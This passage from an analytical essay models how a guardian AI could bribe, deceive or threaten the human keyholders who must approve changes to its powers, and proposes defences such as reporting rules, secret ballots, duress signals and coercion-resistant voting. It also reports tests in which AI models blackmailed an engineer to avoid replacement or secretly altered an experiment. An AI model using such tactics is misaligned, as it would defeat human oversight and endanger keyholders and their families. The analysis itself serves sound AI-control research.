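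price = the smaller of 2(θ + c) and 3c

With θ = 10 and c = 1, the plans cost 22 and 3, so bribing the committee costs 3. Bribing a single decider, who is always pivotal, costs 11, and bribing three keyholders who must all agree costs 33. Replacing one decider with a 2-of-3 rule therefore cuts the price by almost three quarters and makes bribery worthwhile for smaller gains. If wider powers were worth only 5 to the guardian, it would bribe a committee for 3 but not a single decider for 11.

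The guardian has to overcome each keyholder's scruples (c) separately, but pivotal bribes save it from paying for her concern about the outcome (θ), so the common intuition holds only for c. If c were 30, the price would be 80, twice the 40 for a single decider. A keyholder who could not bear to betray her role is therefore a better defence than one who cares deeply about AI policy but thinks her own vote rarely matters. Besides paying c, a persuasive AI can lower it by giving the keyholder a respectable reason to approve.

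### Simpler offers

Pivotal bribes are complicated, and the briber has to know how everyone voted. Suppose instead that the guardian can promise a keyholder money only for her own approval. Her vote might be pivotal, so approving is safe for her only if the payment covers θ. The guardian needs two such keyholders. Leaving c aside, Dal Bó finds that the price returns to about 2θ, or 20.

The price is the same if the guardian sees only whether the change passed. The guardian can then promise each of two keyholders slightly more than θ if the change passes, which gives both a reason to want it. With either kind of offer, two approvals cost twice as much as one.

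Dal Bó reports that when individual votes are secret but the count is public, offers tied to the count can again make the payments negligible. He doubts that anyone could rig a general election this way, because the briber would have to advertise a complicated offer to millions of people. A guardian would have much less trouble explaining it to nine keyholders. Keyholders who vote in secret should therefore publish only whether a change passed, not the vote count.

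### When keyholders cannot predict one another

Dal Bó's simpler offers cost more partly because everyone knows how much everyone else dislikes the change. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the price falls even without pivotal bribes. In the paper's example, three members vote and two approvals are enough. Each member's loss, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. The briber pays a fixed amount b for an approval and wants to be certain the proposal passes.

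If the briber pays only two members, it needs both of them. Either may have a loss close to 1 and will know that her vote could be decisive, so each bribe b has to be 1 and the total is 2.

Now suppose the briber makes the same offer to all three. A member compares b with her loss multiplied by π, the probability that she is pivotal. Suppose the others approve whenever their own losses are below some cutoff v. Each then approves with probability v, so the chance that exactly one of the two approves is

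π = 2v(1 − v)

A member whose loss is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so b = v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v). This is largest at v = 2/3, where b = 8/27, or about 0.30. If the briber offers slightly more than that, no cutoff below 1 is stable and everyone approves. Three bribes of 8/27 total 8/9, which is less than half the cost of bribing two members and less than the cost of bribing a single decider, which is 1.

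Bribing an extra member saves money because each member is then less likely to cast the deciding vote and accepts a smaller bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest plan bribes at least about one and a half times as many members as the threshold requires, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. They also prove that multiplying the committee size and the threshold by the same number increases the total cost by a smaller factor. When members' losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cheapest way to bribe a k-of-n committee is to bribe all n members. The total cost is k times the probability that exactly k members approve if each approves independently with probability k/n. Tripling a 2-of-3 committee to 6-of-9 therefore raises the cost only from 0.89 to 1.64.

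The next table compares the models. The two columns with known losses use θ = 10 and c = 1. In the last column, losses lie between 0 and 1 and there is no c, so its prices are on a different scale.

| Rule | Known losses, pivotal bribes | Known losses, payment for approval | Private losses, payment for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 22 | 0.89 |
| 5-of-9 | 6 | 55 | 1.30 |
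| 7-of-9 | 8 | 77 | 2.14 |
| 9-of-9 | 99 | 99 | 9 |

Adding keyholders without raising the threshold makes bribery cheaper. In the model with private losses, going from 5-of-9 to 5-of-13 lowers the price of bribing a quorum from 1.30 to 1.11, while also raising the threshold, to 7-of-13, increases it to 1.52. Bribing a bare majority of 51 out of 101 keyholders costs only about 4.

These prices assume that the members settle into the voting pattern that is worst for the briber. A guardian that can influence how members expect each other to vote may pay less. If a keyholder under a 5-of-9 rule thinks each colleague is equally likely to approve or refuse, her vote decides the outcome with probability 0.27, and a loss of 10 counts as 2.7 in her decision. If the guardian convinces her that each colleague will approve with probability 0.9, the chance that her vote is decisive falls below 0.5%,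 and the same loss counts as only about 0.05. False reports that colleagues have agreed would therefore reduce the bribes needed as well as make the guardian's arguments more persuasive.

In the model, the briber also makes its offers publicly. Nobody would advertise a bribe, but the guardian might openly offer research support to all nine keyholders' institutions.

### Approaching keyholders one at a time

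A briber can also buy approvals cheaply by making simple offers in sequence. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) describes a leader who approaches committee members one after another and promises each a payment if the proposal comes to a vote. Suppose the guardian needs approval from two of three keyholders to gain wider powers, which would be worth 25 to it and would cost each keyholder 10. If the first keyholder refuses, the guardian can still buy the other two for 20. Her refusal would only delay the change, so she will approve it for almost nothing. The guardian then needs only one of the remaining two keyholders, so the second is in the same position.

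The guardian can bribe each keyholder cheaply because it can replace her. If approval must be unanimous, it cannot replace anyone, and the price returns to 30. The method also requires that keyholders know what has already happened and that none of them can withdraw an approval she has sold. The approvals that thieves collected in advance from two of Drift's council members were binding in roughly this way. A delay during which keyholders could withdraw their approvals would weaken the method, because the first keyholder could reconsider once she saw that the change was about to take effect.

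### Rivals and reports

All these models have only one briber. Dal Bó notes that almost costless capture disappears if two sides compete for votes, but can return if a rival has to pay even a little to take part. A company or government that opposed the guardian would first have to discover the bribery. It would then be paying keyholders for their votes too, so this competition would be a poor safeguard.

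Reporting is a better defence. In Dal Bó's example, keyholders who receive an offer can only approve or refuse. If any report of a bribe stops the change under a 5-of-9 rule, a keyholder who takes a pivotal bribe loses about 9.99, but one who reports it loses nothing. Each keyholder who receives an offer can now prevent the change alone, so the guardian has to pay her the full θ + c to keep quiet and approve. With θ = 10 and c = 1, the cheapest quorum then costs 5 × 11 = 55 instead of 6. If the reporting rule is credible, bribing five people therefore costs five times as much as bribing one, as intuition suggests.

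This works only if reporting is easy. If reporting would bring lost friendships and months of investigation, which she counts as a loss of 12, she would rather take the bribe. Failing to report was also common in the match-fixing survey. The guardian could also add a threat to the bribe, which would make reporting even worse for her. But bribing more people than necessary is risky when some of them may report it. If each keyholder independently reports an offer with probability 0.25, the chance that nobody does is 24% for five offers and 8% for nine.

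Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether groups are harder to corrupt than individuals. In some bribery games, people who decided together behaved more corruptly than people who decided alone, and talk of profit displaced concern for others. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) had two people decide jointly whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once but reduced bribes when it was repeated. Keyholders may behave differently, since the guardian can approach them separately and they have more to lose than players in a game.

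### What an AI could offer

An AI without a bank account could still offer valuable favors. It might design a treatment for a keyholder's sick child, solve a scientific problem she has worked on for decades, or make her brother's company succeed. Politicians often bargain with favors instead of money. Chen and Zápal mention that President Lyndon Johnson won a congressman's support for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research facility at a university in the congressman's state.

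A gift to other people may be more effective than a gift to the keyholder herself. Dal Bó points out that a briber can make pivotal promises to the people a voter represents. Suppose the guardian promises to build a vaccine factory in each keyholder's country if her approval is pivotal. Her compatriots would then understand why she approved, so approving would do much less damage to her reputation. If more keyholders approve than the quorum requires, none of them is pivotal and the guardian doesn't have to build any factories.

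Rewards lose much of their value if the change could lead to catastrophe. Money is worth little to a keyholder who expects society to collapse, and an AI that has gained unlimited power may have no reason to pay her. The large part of a pivotal bribe is especially likely to go unpaid, because it falls due only after her approval has given the guardian what it wanted. If she thinks no payment could make up for the result, a pivotal bribe cannot make approval her best choice.

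She may still accept an ordinary bribe if she thinks her vote hardly matters. Suppose she values the loss at 10,000 and believes that each of her eight colleagues will approve with probability 0.9. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the expected loss from her own approval is then only about 46, though that is still a high price compared with the earlier examples. She might spend the money before any catastrophe, or give it to somebody she loves.

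The guardian's promises are more believable when it bribes keyholders to block a correction by doing nothing. If they refuse to narrow its powers, life goes on as before, money keeps its value, and the guardian may need the same people again next year.

### Making the promise believable

Courts do not enforce bribes, so a keyholder has to trust the guardian to pay. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its word, and suggests that a corporation dealing with successive legislatures might do so to protect its reputation. An AI that has worked with keyholders for years could have built a similar reputation by keeping many small, innocent promises.

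The guardian could also pay in advance. Chen and Zápal find that this helps the briber even though it may have to pay some members in full. Money already spent does not reduce what the briber stands to gain by continuing, so the remaining members can see that it will keep buying votes. The first few keyholders might receive full compensation for their losses, and the later ones almost nothing. But paying in advance shifts the risk to the guardian, because a keyholder can take the money and vote as she likes.

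A program can protect both sides of a bribe. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, members vote on a blockchain, usually in proportion to the tokens they own. In *DAO Decentralization* (2023), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built the first working prototype of a dark DAO, a system that secretly buys votes in DAOs and pays people only if they vote as directed. The prototype uses secure hardware to hide who takes part. They did not consider dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large owners still decided many votes, but they showed that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as voting power spreads. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) lists effective countermeasures as an unsolved problem and warns that dark DAOs defeat existing schemes against vote buying.

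Secure hardware can give a buyer control over someone else's key. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a digital wallet that undermines the usual assumption that one person controls each private key. Suppose a keyholder creates her key inside a sealed chip that signs only what an agreed program allows. She could use the program to sell the guardian her vote on one amendment and remain free to vote on everything else. The chip would prevent her from going back on the sale, and the guardian would never need to see the key.

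Cryptographers have a partial answer, called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a person knows her own key. She has to run so many small calculations that a sealed chip could not do them all, so she must do some outside the chip, and those are enough to reveal the key to her. Earlier versions needed old Bitcoin-mining equipment. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) makes the calculations depend on one another, so that far fewer are enough and ordinary computers could probably do them.

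Such a proof is most useful against bribes to refuse. To buy an approval, the guardian needs only one signature, and it can check that the signature is valid. But if it wants to buy a refusal, it needs to be sure that the keyholder won't sign before the deadline, and it can't be sure if she knows her key, because she can always sign elsewhere. However, a keyholder who knows her key can also copy and sell it, which a locked signing device is meant to prevent.

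The guardian probably wouldn't need any of this technology to bribe only nine keyholders. Dark DAOs help a briber deal with thousands of strangers, but the guardian knows its keyholders personally. Programmable payments would be more useful if it wanted to bribe the people who appoint the keyholders.

blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* describes such an attempt, made as a test. blockful, a company that studies how DAOs can be captured, paid 1.4 ether to rent votes through a service called LobbyFi in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council. Any nine of the council's twelve keyholders can make emergency changes to a blockchain network, so four captured seats would be enough to block a change. blockful announced the purchase within minutes, and other voters used votes they had held in reserve to keep it from winning a seat. blockful later estimated that a guaranteed seat would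 cost about $8.5 million. Real attackers would not have announced the purchase, so the test is weak evidence of whether the other voters would have noticed in time.

### Secret or attributable approvals

If the guardian cannot see who approved, it cannot offer pivotal bribes. In Dal Bó's comparison of secret and public votes, c is the value to a member of keeping their position. When votes are public, the committee's constituents replace only the members who voted for a bad proposal. When votes are secret, they cannot tell who was responsible, so they replace every member if a bad proposal passes. With θ = 10 and c = 1, bribing a 2-of-3 committee costs 3 when votes are public and 22 when they are secret.

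Secrecy stops raising the price once c exceeds 2θ. Public votes then have the further advantage of making it possible to remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones. For a threshold k, the turning point is kθ, since the guardian compares k(θ + c) with (k + 1)c. Under a 5-of-9 rule with θ = 10, secrecy raises the price until c reaches 50. Secrecy is useful over a wider range of c in larger groups, because pivotal bribes save the briber more.

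The same reasoning explains why general elections use secret ballots while legislators usually vote in public. A private voter answers to nobody, so c is close to zero, but a legislator may lose her seat over how she votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), which presents an early version of Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, also concluded that transparent voting makes bribery cheaper.

Secrecy protects the keyholders only if the guardian cannot see the votes. Dal Bó notes that if the briber has a spy in a secret ballot, a public vote is better, because at least everyone then knows what the briber knows. A guardian that runs the voting software is in effect such a spy. Keyholders may also want to prove how they voted so that they can collect a bribe. To prevent this, they would have to sign in a supervised room without cameras or phones, like a polling booth.

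Boneh and Komlo designed hybrid signatures that hide the signers from everyone except the holder of a tracing key. These come close to what keyholders need, because the guardian would see only that a change had passed. The guardian must not run the combiner, the program that assembles the signature, because whoever runs it can see who signed. Splitting the tracing key among several people makes it harder for the guardian to obtain. Those people should use the key only when there is evidence of fraud. If they routinely published the names a year later, the guardian could promise to pay pivotal bribes then.

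### Agreements among the keyholders

Keyholders could make themselves more expensive to bribe by signing a binding agreement before anybody offers them money. Dal Bó shows that members can raise the price of capture as high as they like by agreeing that those who approve must pay those who refuse. Even a simple deposit would help. If each of three keyholders forfeits 50 for approving a change that widens the guardian's powers, c rises from 1 to 51, and the price of two approvals rises from 3 to 122.

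But the contract applies equally to corrupt and honest approvals, so if wider powers were needed, the keyholders would have to pay for making the correct decision. They would also need enough money for the deposits, and someone to enforce the agreement. Dal Bó suggests that political parties fill that role for legislators by making deals among them credible.

Another of his proposals needs no deposits. After hearing the briber's offers, the members vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for this decision. With three members, θ = 10 and c left aside, the price of preventing the switch to unanimity depends on how many members must support it. If all three must, the guardian needs to pay only one member 10. If two are enough, the price is 20. If any one member can demand unanimity, the guardian has to pay all three, 30 in total. But every member then has a veto, and Dal Bó accepts that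 a real committee could hardly function that way.

A few incorruptible keyholders can make a high threshold work like unanimity. Suppose three of the nine would never take a bribe. Under 5-of-9, the guardian makes pivotal offers to the other six and pays 6 in total. Under 6-of-9, it needs all six, so each is pivotal and the price rises to 66. But if only two keyholders are incorruptible, the guardian can make offers to seven people, one more than it needs, and the price falls to 7. Nobody can count incorruptible people reliably enough to set a threshold this precisely.

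### Tracing keys that keyholders have sold

A keyholder might also sell her share of a secret. According to Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), cryptographers introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021 to discourage such sales, and more efficient versions followed in 2024. Sellers put their shares into a program, called a reconstruction box, that produces the secret once the buyer adds enough other shares. Investigators who obtain the box can test it to find out whose shares it contains.

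Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) showed in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* that sellers can easily build boxes that defeat the tracing in all the earlier schemes, and they designed stronger ones. But this kind of tracing applies only when the sellers have fewer than k shares, because a group with k or more can reconstruct the secret and hand it over, which leaves nothing useful to trace (*Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing*, 2026). For the nine keyholders, tracing could therefore expose up to four people who sell their shares, but not a full quorum.

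Investigators can sometimes trace a full quorum when the buyer wants to use a key repeatedly. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, considers keyholders who can jointly decrypt messages. Without tracing, a quorum could sell a decoding program that reveals nothing about who made it, for what the paper calls a "risk-free profit". With common schemes, the quorum could even work out innocent colleagues' key shares and frame those colleagues. The paper's scheme lets investigators give the program specially prepared messages and identify at least one of the people who built it.

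This defense relies on a whistleblower to hand over the program. The sellers can avoid it by keeping the program and decrypting messages for the buyer anonymously, although they would then see each message first and might use its contents themselves. An AI that wants to change its objectives may need a quorum's approval only once, so the keyholders can sign the change without selling a key or a program. Signatures that identify the signers would show who approved the change, but not whether anybody paid them. Investigators would still have to find the payment after the AI had gained its new powers, and a keyholder who expects the AI to control the investigation has little reason to fear being caught.

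## Threatening keyholders

The guardian has to pay a bribe that works, but it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so it can use the same means to threaten the next keyholder. Suppose it has enough money either to bribe one keyholder or to ruin one with lawsuits. The bribe gets it one approval. But if it threatens five keyholders with lawsuits and they all give in, it gets the five approvals it needs under a 5-of-9 rule without spending anything.

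Refusals make threats risky for the guardian. If each keyholder would refuse with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal rises from 20% when the guardian threatens one keyholder to 87% when it threatens all nine. After a refusal, the guardian must either carry out the threat, which may expose it, or show the other keyholders that it was bluffing.

### What makes a threat believable

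Punishing a keyholder who has already refused uses some of the guardian's resources and does not change her vote, so she may doubt that it would carry out its threat. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) shows why it might. In the paper's model, a group approaches officials one at a time, and each official knows how the group treated the earlier ones.

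Suppose the guardian approaches two keyholders in turn. Punishing a keyholder costs the guardian 1 and the keyholder 4, and both keyholders initially see a 10% chance that the guardian always punishes refusal. If it doesn't, it has no reason to punish the second keyholder, because there is no later keyholder to influence. If the first refuses and goes unpunished, the second knows she won't be punished either and demands her full price. If the guardian punishes the first, the second raises her estimate to 25%, expects to lose 1 by refusing, and accepts a bribe smaller by 1. This saving just covers the cost of the punishment. In the model's solution, the first keyholder faces a 40% chance of punishment if she refuses, compared with 10% if she were the only keyholder.

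With three keyholders, the guardian gains more from a frightening reputation and is certain to harm the first one if she refuses. Adding keyholders can therefore make threats more believable. However, each official in the model can grant a separate favour, while keyholders decide together. Once enough of them have refused, the vote is lost, and a frightening reputation saves the guardian nothing on later bribes unless it expects to face the same people in future votes.

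Threatening many keyholders at once is harder if the guardian can punish only a few. Suppose there are nine keyholders, and each regards giving in as a loss of 11. The guardian can punish only one, chosen at random from those who refuse, and that person would lose 90. If all nine refuse, each expects to lose 10, so refusing is better. If one gives in, the other eight each expect to lose 11.25 by refusing, so they would rather give in too. The guardian can also undermine joint refusal by saying in advance whom it would punish first, but only if it can see who refused.

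### Silver or lead

Drug cartels in Colombia gave judges and officials a choice between silver and lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model an official with a salary w, to whom a corrupt deal would cost c in guilt and risk. A group offers her a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. She accepts if

w + b − c ≥ w − p, or b ≥ c − p

Every unit of threat therefore saves the group one unit of bribe. The group pays only those who accept and punishes only those who refuse, so threats are cheaper when most people accept. Suppose a fifth of officials always refuse, and a bribe or punishment costs the group the square of its size, because large ones are harder to arrange. The table gives the cheapest combinations of bribe and threat.

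| Cost of the deal to the official (c) | Group's means | Bribe | Threat | Official's gain or loss | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | Bribes and threats | 2 | 8 | −8 | 20 |
| 20 | Bribes only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 20 | Bribes and threats | 4 | 16 | −16 | 80 |

When c is 10, the threat cuts the bribe from 10 to 2, which makes much smaller favours worth pursuing. Threats also lower the bribes needed when keyholders can stop a change by reporting a bribe. In the earlier example, that rule raised the price of five approvals to 55, and a believable threat of 8 against anyone who refuses or reports would cut it to 15.

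The official ends up 8 worse off whether she accepts or refuses. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats deter able people from taking office, because they can do better elsewhere. Higher pay could compensate them, but it might have to be very high if they fear violence. A keyholder with young children may be among the first to decline the role, and those still willing may be less suitable.

The paper also describes a campaign by the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, which demanded the resignation of 463 mayors in June 2002. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead. The guardian would block every change, without winning any votes, if a similar campaign made five of the nine keyholders resign and nobody replaced them.

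Dal Bó and colleagues consider three punishments: violence, legal harassment and smear campaigns. The last two would suit an AI better than violence because they consist mostly of writing. Unlike a bribe, they also don't need the keyholder's cooperation.

### Better pay and more attacks

*Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, February 2026) tests what criminals do when officials become harder to bribe. Italian law pays mayors 28.6% more in towns with over 5,000 residents. An earlier version of the paper (Pulejo and Querubín 2023) puts their monthly pay at €1,953 below that threshold and €2,511 above it. Pay for members of the mayor's cabinet more than triples.

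A regression discontinuity design can compare towns just below 5,000 residents with towns just above. The two groups should be alike except in officials' pay, so a sudden jump in attacks at that line is probably an effect of pay. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) reports data on 2,464 criminal attacks between 2014 and 2020. Mayors and cabinets in towns just above the line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack, an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations.

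Better-paid officials also ran cleaner tenders. They less often priced contracts just below the limits that trigger closer monitoring, and they invited roughly a quarter more firms to bid for public works. Mayors on either side of the pay cutoff hardly differed in age, education or occupation, so better pay seems to have changed how officials behaved more than who took office. Pulejo and Querubín note that typical bribes were only €2,000 to €3,000, so a higher salary could easily make them less tempting. In their reading, criminals turned to violence because better-paid officials resisted bribes.

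The evidence for that reading is indirect, because Pulejo and Querubín could observe contracts and attacks but not refused bribes. Attacks on councillors, who got no raise, did not increase, which supports that reading. But the increase in attacks was clear for mayors and not for cabinet members, whose pay rose far more in proportion. Pulejo and Querubín attribute this to the mayors' greater power. The effects of higher pay also faded after three years.

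Making keyholders harder to bribe may therefore expose them to threats. In the table, doubling the cost of a corrupt deal doubles the threat from 8 to 16 and raises the smallest favour worth pursuing from 20 to 80. A group with little at stake would then give up, but a guardian trying to preserve its objectives may have a great deal at stake. Keyholders who agree to forfeit a deposit if they vote corruptly should have protection against threats before the agreement starts.

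### Would an AI threaten anyone?

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models had a reason to harm the people they worked for. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the setting as fictional, with emails from an invented company. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, gives the best-known example, in which Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that the engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. Anthropic tested 16 models, and at least some from every developer resorted to harmful acts when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

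Later models do much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the earlier blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tool use. The model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and act like an AI in fiction. In one experiment, training on descriptions of Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas also worked well, even though in the tests the AI itself faces the dilemma.

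Good scores can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models. The Jerusalem Post reports perfect scores for Claude models since Haiku 4.5. Only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had that training, so the later models' scores are better evidence of a real change, though these models may still recognize a famous test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario with models from several developers, and the models either refused or ran out of space while apparently refusing. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

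In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in models from six developers. In 11 of 20 attempts at one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it had objected to. Ten other models never did so in 200 attempts. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict what models do in ordinary work.

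In one real case, a volunteer who maintains a programming library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Such attacks are one of the punishments that Dal Bó and colleagues describe.

An AI willing to threaten someone also needs the power to carry out the threat. In the 2025 test, the researchers supplied the secret and the means of revealing it. The guardian's work may give it both. If it protects hospital networks, it may be able to read a keyholder's medical records or stop protecting the hospital that treats her son. It could also hire people to do what it cannot do itself. Limiting its access would weaken these threats even if nobody could be sure of its intentions.

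Even a guardian that would never hurt anyone may frighten keyholders who know what it could do. If a keyholder votes to leave its powers alone out of fear, she has no threat to report, but her vote is as unreliable as one the guardian obtained by coercion.

### Attacks on people known to hold keys

Cryptocurrency owners can often move large sums with a key they alone hold. An attacker then only has to force one person to make a transfer, with no bank in between, as Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders*. The industry calls this a wrench attack.

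Fortune (2025) reports 18 physical attacks in 2023 and 24 in 2024, according to a list kept by Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin user. The security company CertiK, which keeps its own list, documents 72 attacks in 2025 in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, up 75% from 2024. CertiK counted 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, according to The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026). All these figures probably miss many attacks, because victims often stay silent.

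Leaked data can help attackers find cryptocurrency owners to threaten. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which counted 19 incidents in France in 2025 and 30 by the middle of 2026. The firm considers leaked data the most likely cause. A tax official had allegedly sold files with the names, addresses and holdings of wealthy owners, and a tax-reporting company later disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users.

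By early 2026, attackers were targeting owners' family members or acquaintances in 25% to 30% of cases worldwide and over 40% in France. ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Investors Up Security* describes kidnappers who cut off a finger of a crypto millionaire's father to make the son pay. CertiK explains that relatives and employees often have more predictable routines and less training than the owner.

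The share of attempts that ended in payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes the fall to less selective attacks in France, which displaced carefully planned ones. A superhuman AI would plan carefully, so the 2024 figure may better indicate how often its threats would work. But these victims were giving up their own money, and a keyholder might resist longer if giving in would endanger millions of people.

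A quorum makes attacking one person much less attractive, because under a 5-of-9 rule the attacker still needs four more approvals. But it also increases the number of people who need protection. If each keyholder has five close relatives, nine keyholders and their families make 54 people, and thirteen keyholders and their families make 78.

### Protecting the people and their votes

Experts quoted in The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2025) recommend that cryptocurrency owners divide their money, keep a low profile and plan for an attack. Keyholders have already divided their authority. A low profile would help protect them from criminals, but the guardian knows whom it advises and could pass on their names. To hide from the guardian, keyholders would have to give up its advice and keep their travel and messages off any system it can read.

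Keyholders' families may need guards, private addresses and help to move at short notice. Keyholders also need a lawyer whose fees someone else pays. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity from prosecution can shield honest officials from malicious lawsuits, though it also shields corrupt ones, and that immunity reduces corruption when courts are weak. Immunity for keyholders could cover how they vote but not accepting a bribe.

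A duress signal lets a keyholder ask for help while seeming to obey. She might enter a second passcode that appears to approve the change but warns her colleagues. The warning has to travel over a system the guardian does not run and arrive before the change takes effect, which usually requires a time delay. If the signal cancelled the whole vote, it could block a correction, as a false report could, so the organizers should set aside only her vote and call in a substitute.

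Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson took this idea further in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). Each voter privately receives a secret credential and can invent false ones that look the same. A voter under threat can use a false credential or hand it over, then vote with the real one when nobody is watching. The counting system accepts both votes, mixes them with everyone else's and discards those with false credentials without revealing which they were, so the coercer cannot tell whether she obeyed. But she needs a private moment to cast her real vote, which she may not have if the guardian controls her phone and computer.

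The method also protects a small group less well than a large electorate. Suppose the guardian threatens five of the nine keyholders to make them refuse a correction. If the correction passes under a 5-of-9 rule, at least one of the five must have disobeyed, because the other four could not have passed it alone. The guardian would not know who disobeyed, but it could threaten in advance to punish all five. That threat is harder to carry out and may be less believable. If the guardian threatens only four keyholders and nobody publishes the vote count, it cannot tell from a successful correction whether any of them disobeyed.

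The simplest way to guard against coerced approvals is to count only those given in a guarded room, as the root zone's officers do. A stolen key would not work anywhere else, and each keyholder could speak alone with an official before signing. But someone holding a keyholder's daughter hostage could still make the keyholder say that all was well. The official could have the police check on close relatives before the signing, though this would mean some loss of privacy.

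A guarded room doesn't help if a threat keeps a keyholder at home, because her absence counts as a refusal. Reserve keyholders could fill empty places. If the organizers chose them by lot on the day, the guardian would have to threaten the whole reserve, or threaten some of them and hope they were chosen. But a substitute called in at short notice may understand the amendment less well, and the guardian could drive away experienced keyholders to get replacements who are easier to influence.

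### Secret votes and public trust

Secret votes protect keyholders from punishment for how they voted, but they also prevent the public from removing those who gave in to threats. If keyholders' names were also secret, nobody outside could check whether a keyholder works for the guardian's developer, or notice that she has vanished. Journalists and colleagues can protect a well-known keyholder by asking questions when she suddenly changes her mind.

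Publishing the names but not the votes is a reasonable compromise. The public could examine each keyholder's background and interests, while the guardian would have more trouble punishing individuals for their votes. But keyholders' families would still be exposed to threats, and voters could judge the group only by its decisions. Keyholders could publish their reasons for and against each change without saying who held which view, although an AI with detailed information about them might identify them from their writing.

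As with bribes, publishing individual votes later would only postpone the problem, because the guardian could punish keyholders then. If the keyholders pass an amendment that removes the guardian's access to private records and its ability to pay people, the guardian may no longer be able to carry out its threats, unless it prepared them beforehand. If the amendment fails, the guardian keeps the means to punish those who supported it.

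If a tracing key were split among several people, investigators could instead open individual votes only when they had evidence of coercion. The people sharing the key would need much the same protection as the keyholders, since the guardian could threaten them to learn who had voted against it.

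## Weaknesses that keyholders share

A single misleading summary can deceive all nine keyholders who read it, and a single threat against the group can frighten everyone in it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. A 5-of-9 rule looked about ten times safer than 3-of-5 when the guardian AI had a 10% chance of capturing each keyholder, but that comparison assumed each capture was independent of the others.

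### One cause that reaches everyone

Suppose that with probability q, some weakness lets the guardian capture every keyholder. Otherwise it captures each one independently with probability p. If B is the binomial probability of at least k independent captures, the rule fails with probability

P(failure) = q + (1 − q) × B

The table uses p = 0.1.

| Rule | q = 0 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.02 |
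|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0096 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 51-of-101 | under 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

At q = 0.02, the four extra keyholders reduce the risk by only a quarter. Adding more keyholders or requiring unanimity can't bring the risk below 0.02, because the AI can use the shared weakness to capture all of them. Halving q reduces the risk more than adding keyholders does, so five keyholders with q = 0.01 are safer than a hundred with q = 0.02.

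Reliability engineers use much the same calculation for pumps and valves. In their beta-factor model, a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once. Here, each keyholder's total chance of capture is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, and the shared weakness accounts for 0.02 of that, so β is about 0.17. Engineers can estimate β from the records of many plants, but nobody has such records for people facing a superhuman AI, so any value of q is a guess.

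A weakness does much less damage if it reaches only some of the keyholders. If it captures three of the nine, the guardian still needs two of the other six, and a 5-of-9 rule fails with probability 0.003. If it captures four, the probability is 0.009, and if it captures five, it is 0.021, the same as if it captured all nine. The number of keyholders who share a weakness should therefore stay well below the threshold, and also below the size of a blocking set, which is only three under a 7-of-9 rule.

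Shared weaknesses also undermine reporting, which was the best argument for a larger group. When each keyholder had a 0.5 chance of giving in and a 0.25 chance of reporting the approach, a 12-of-23 rule kept the guardian's chance of success below 1%. But suppose that in one attempt out of ten, the guardian uses a trick that nobody recognizes or reports. It then captures the 12 keyholders it needs in half of those attempts, so its overall chance of success is at least 5%.

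### When some attempts are stronger than others

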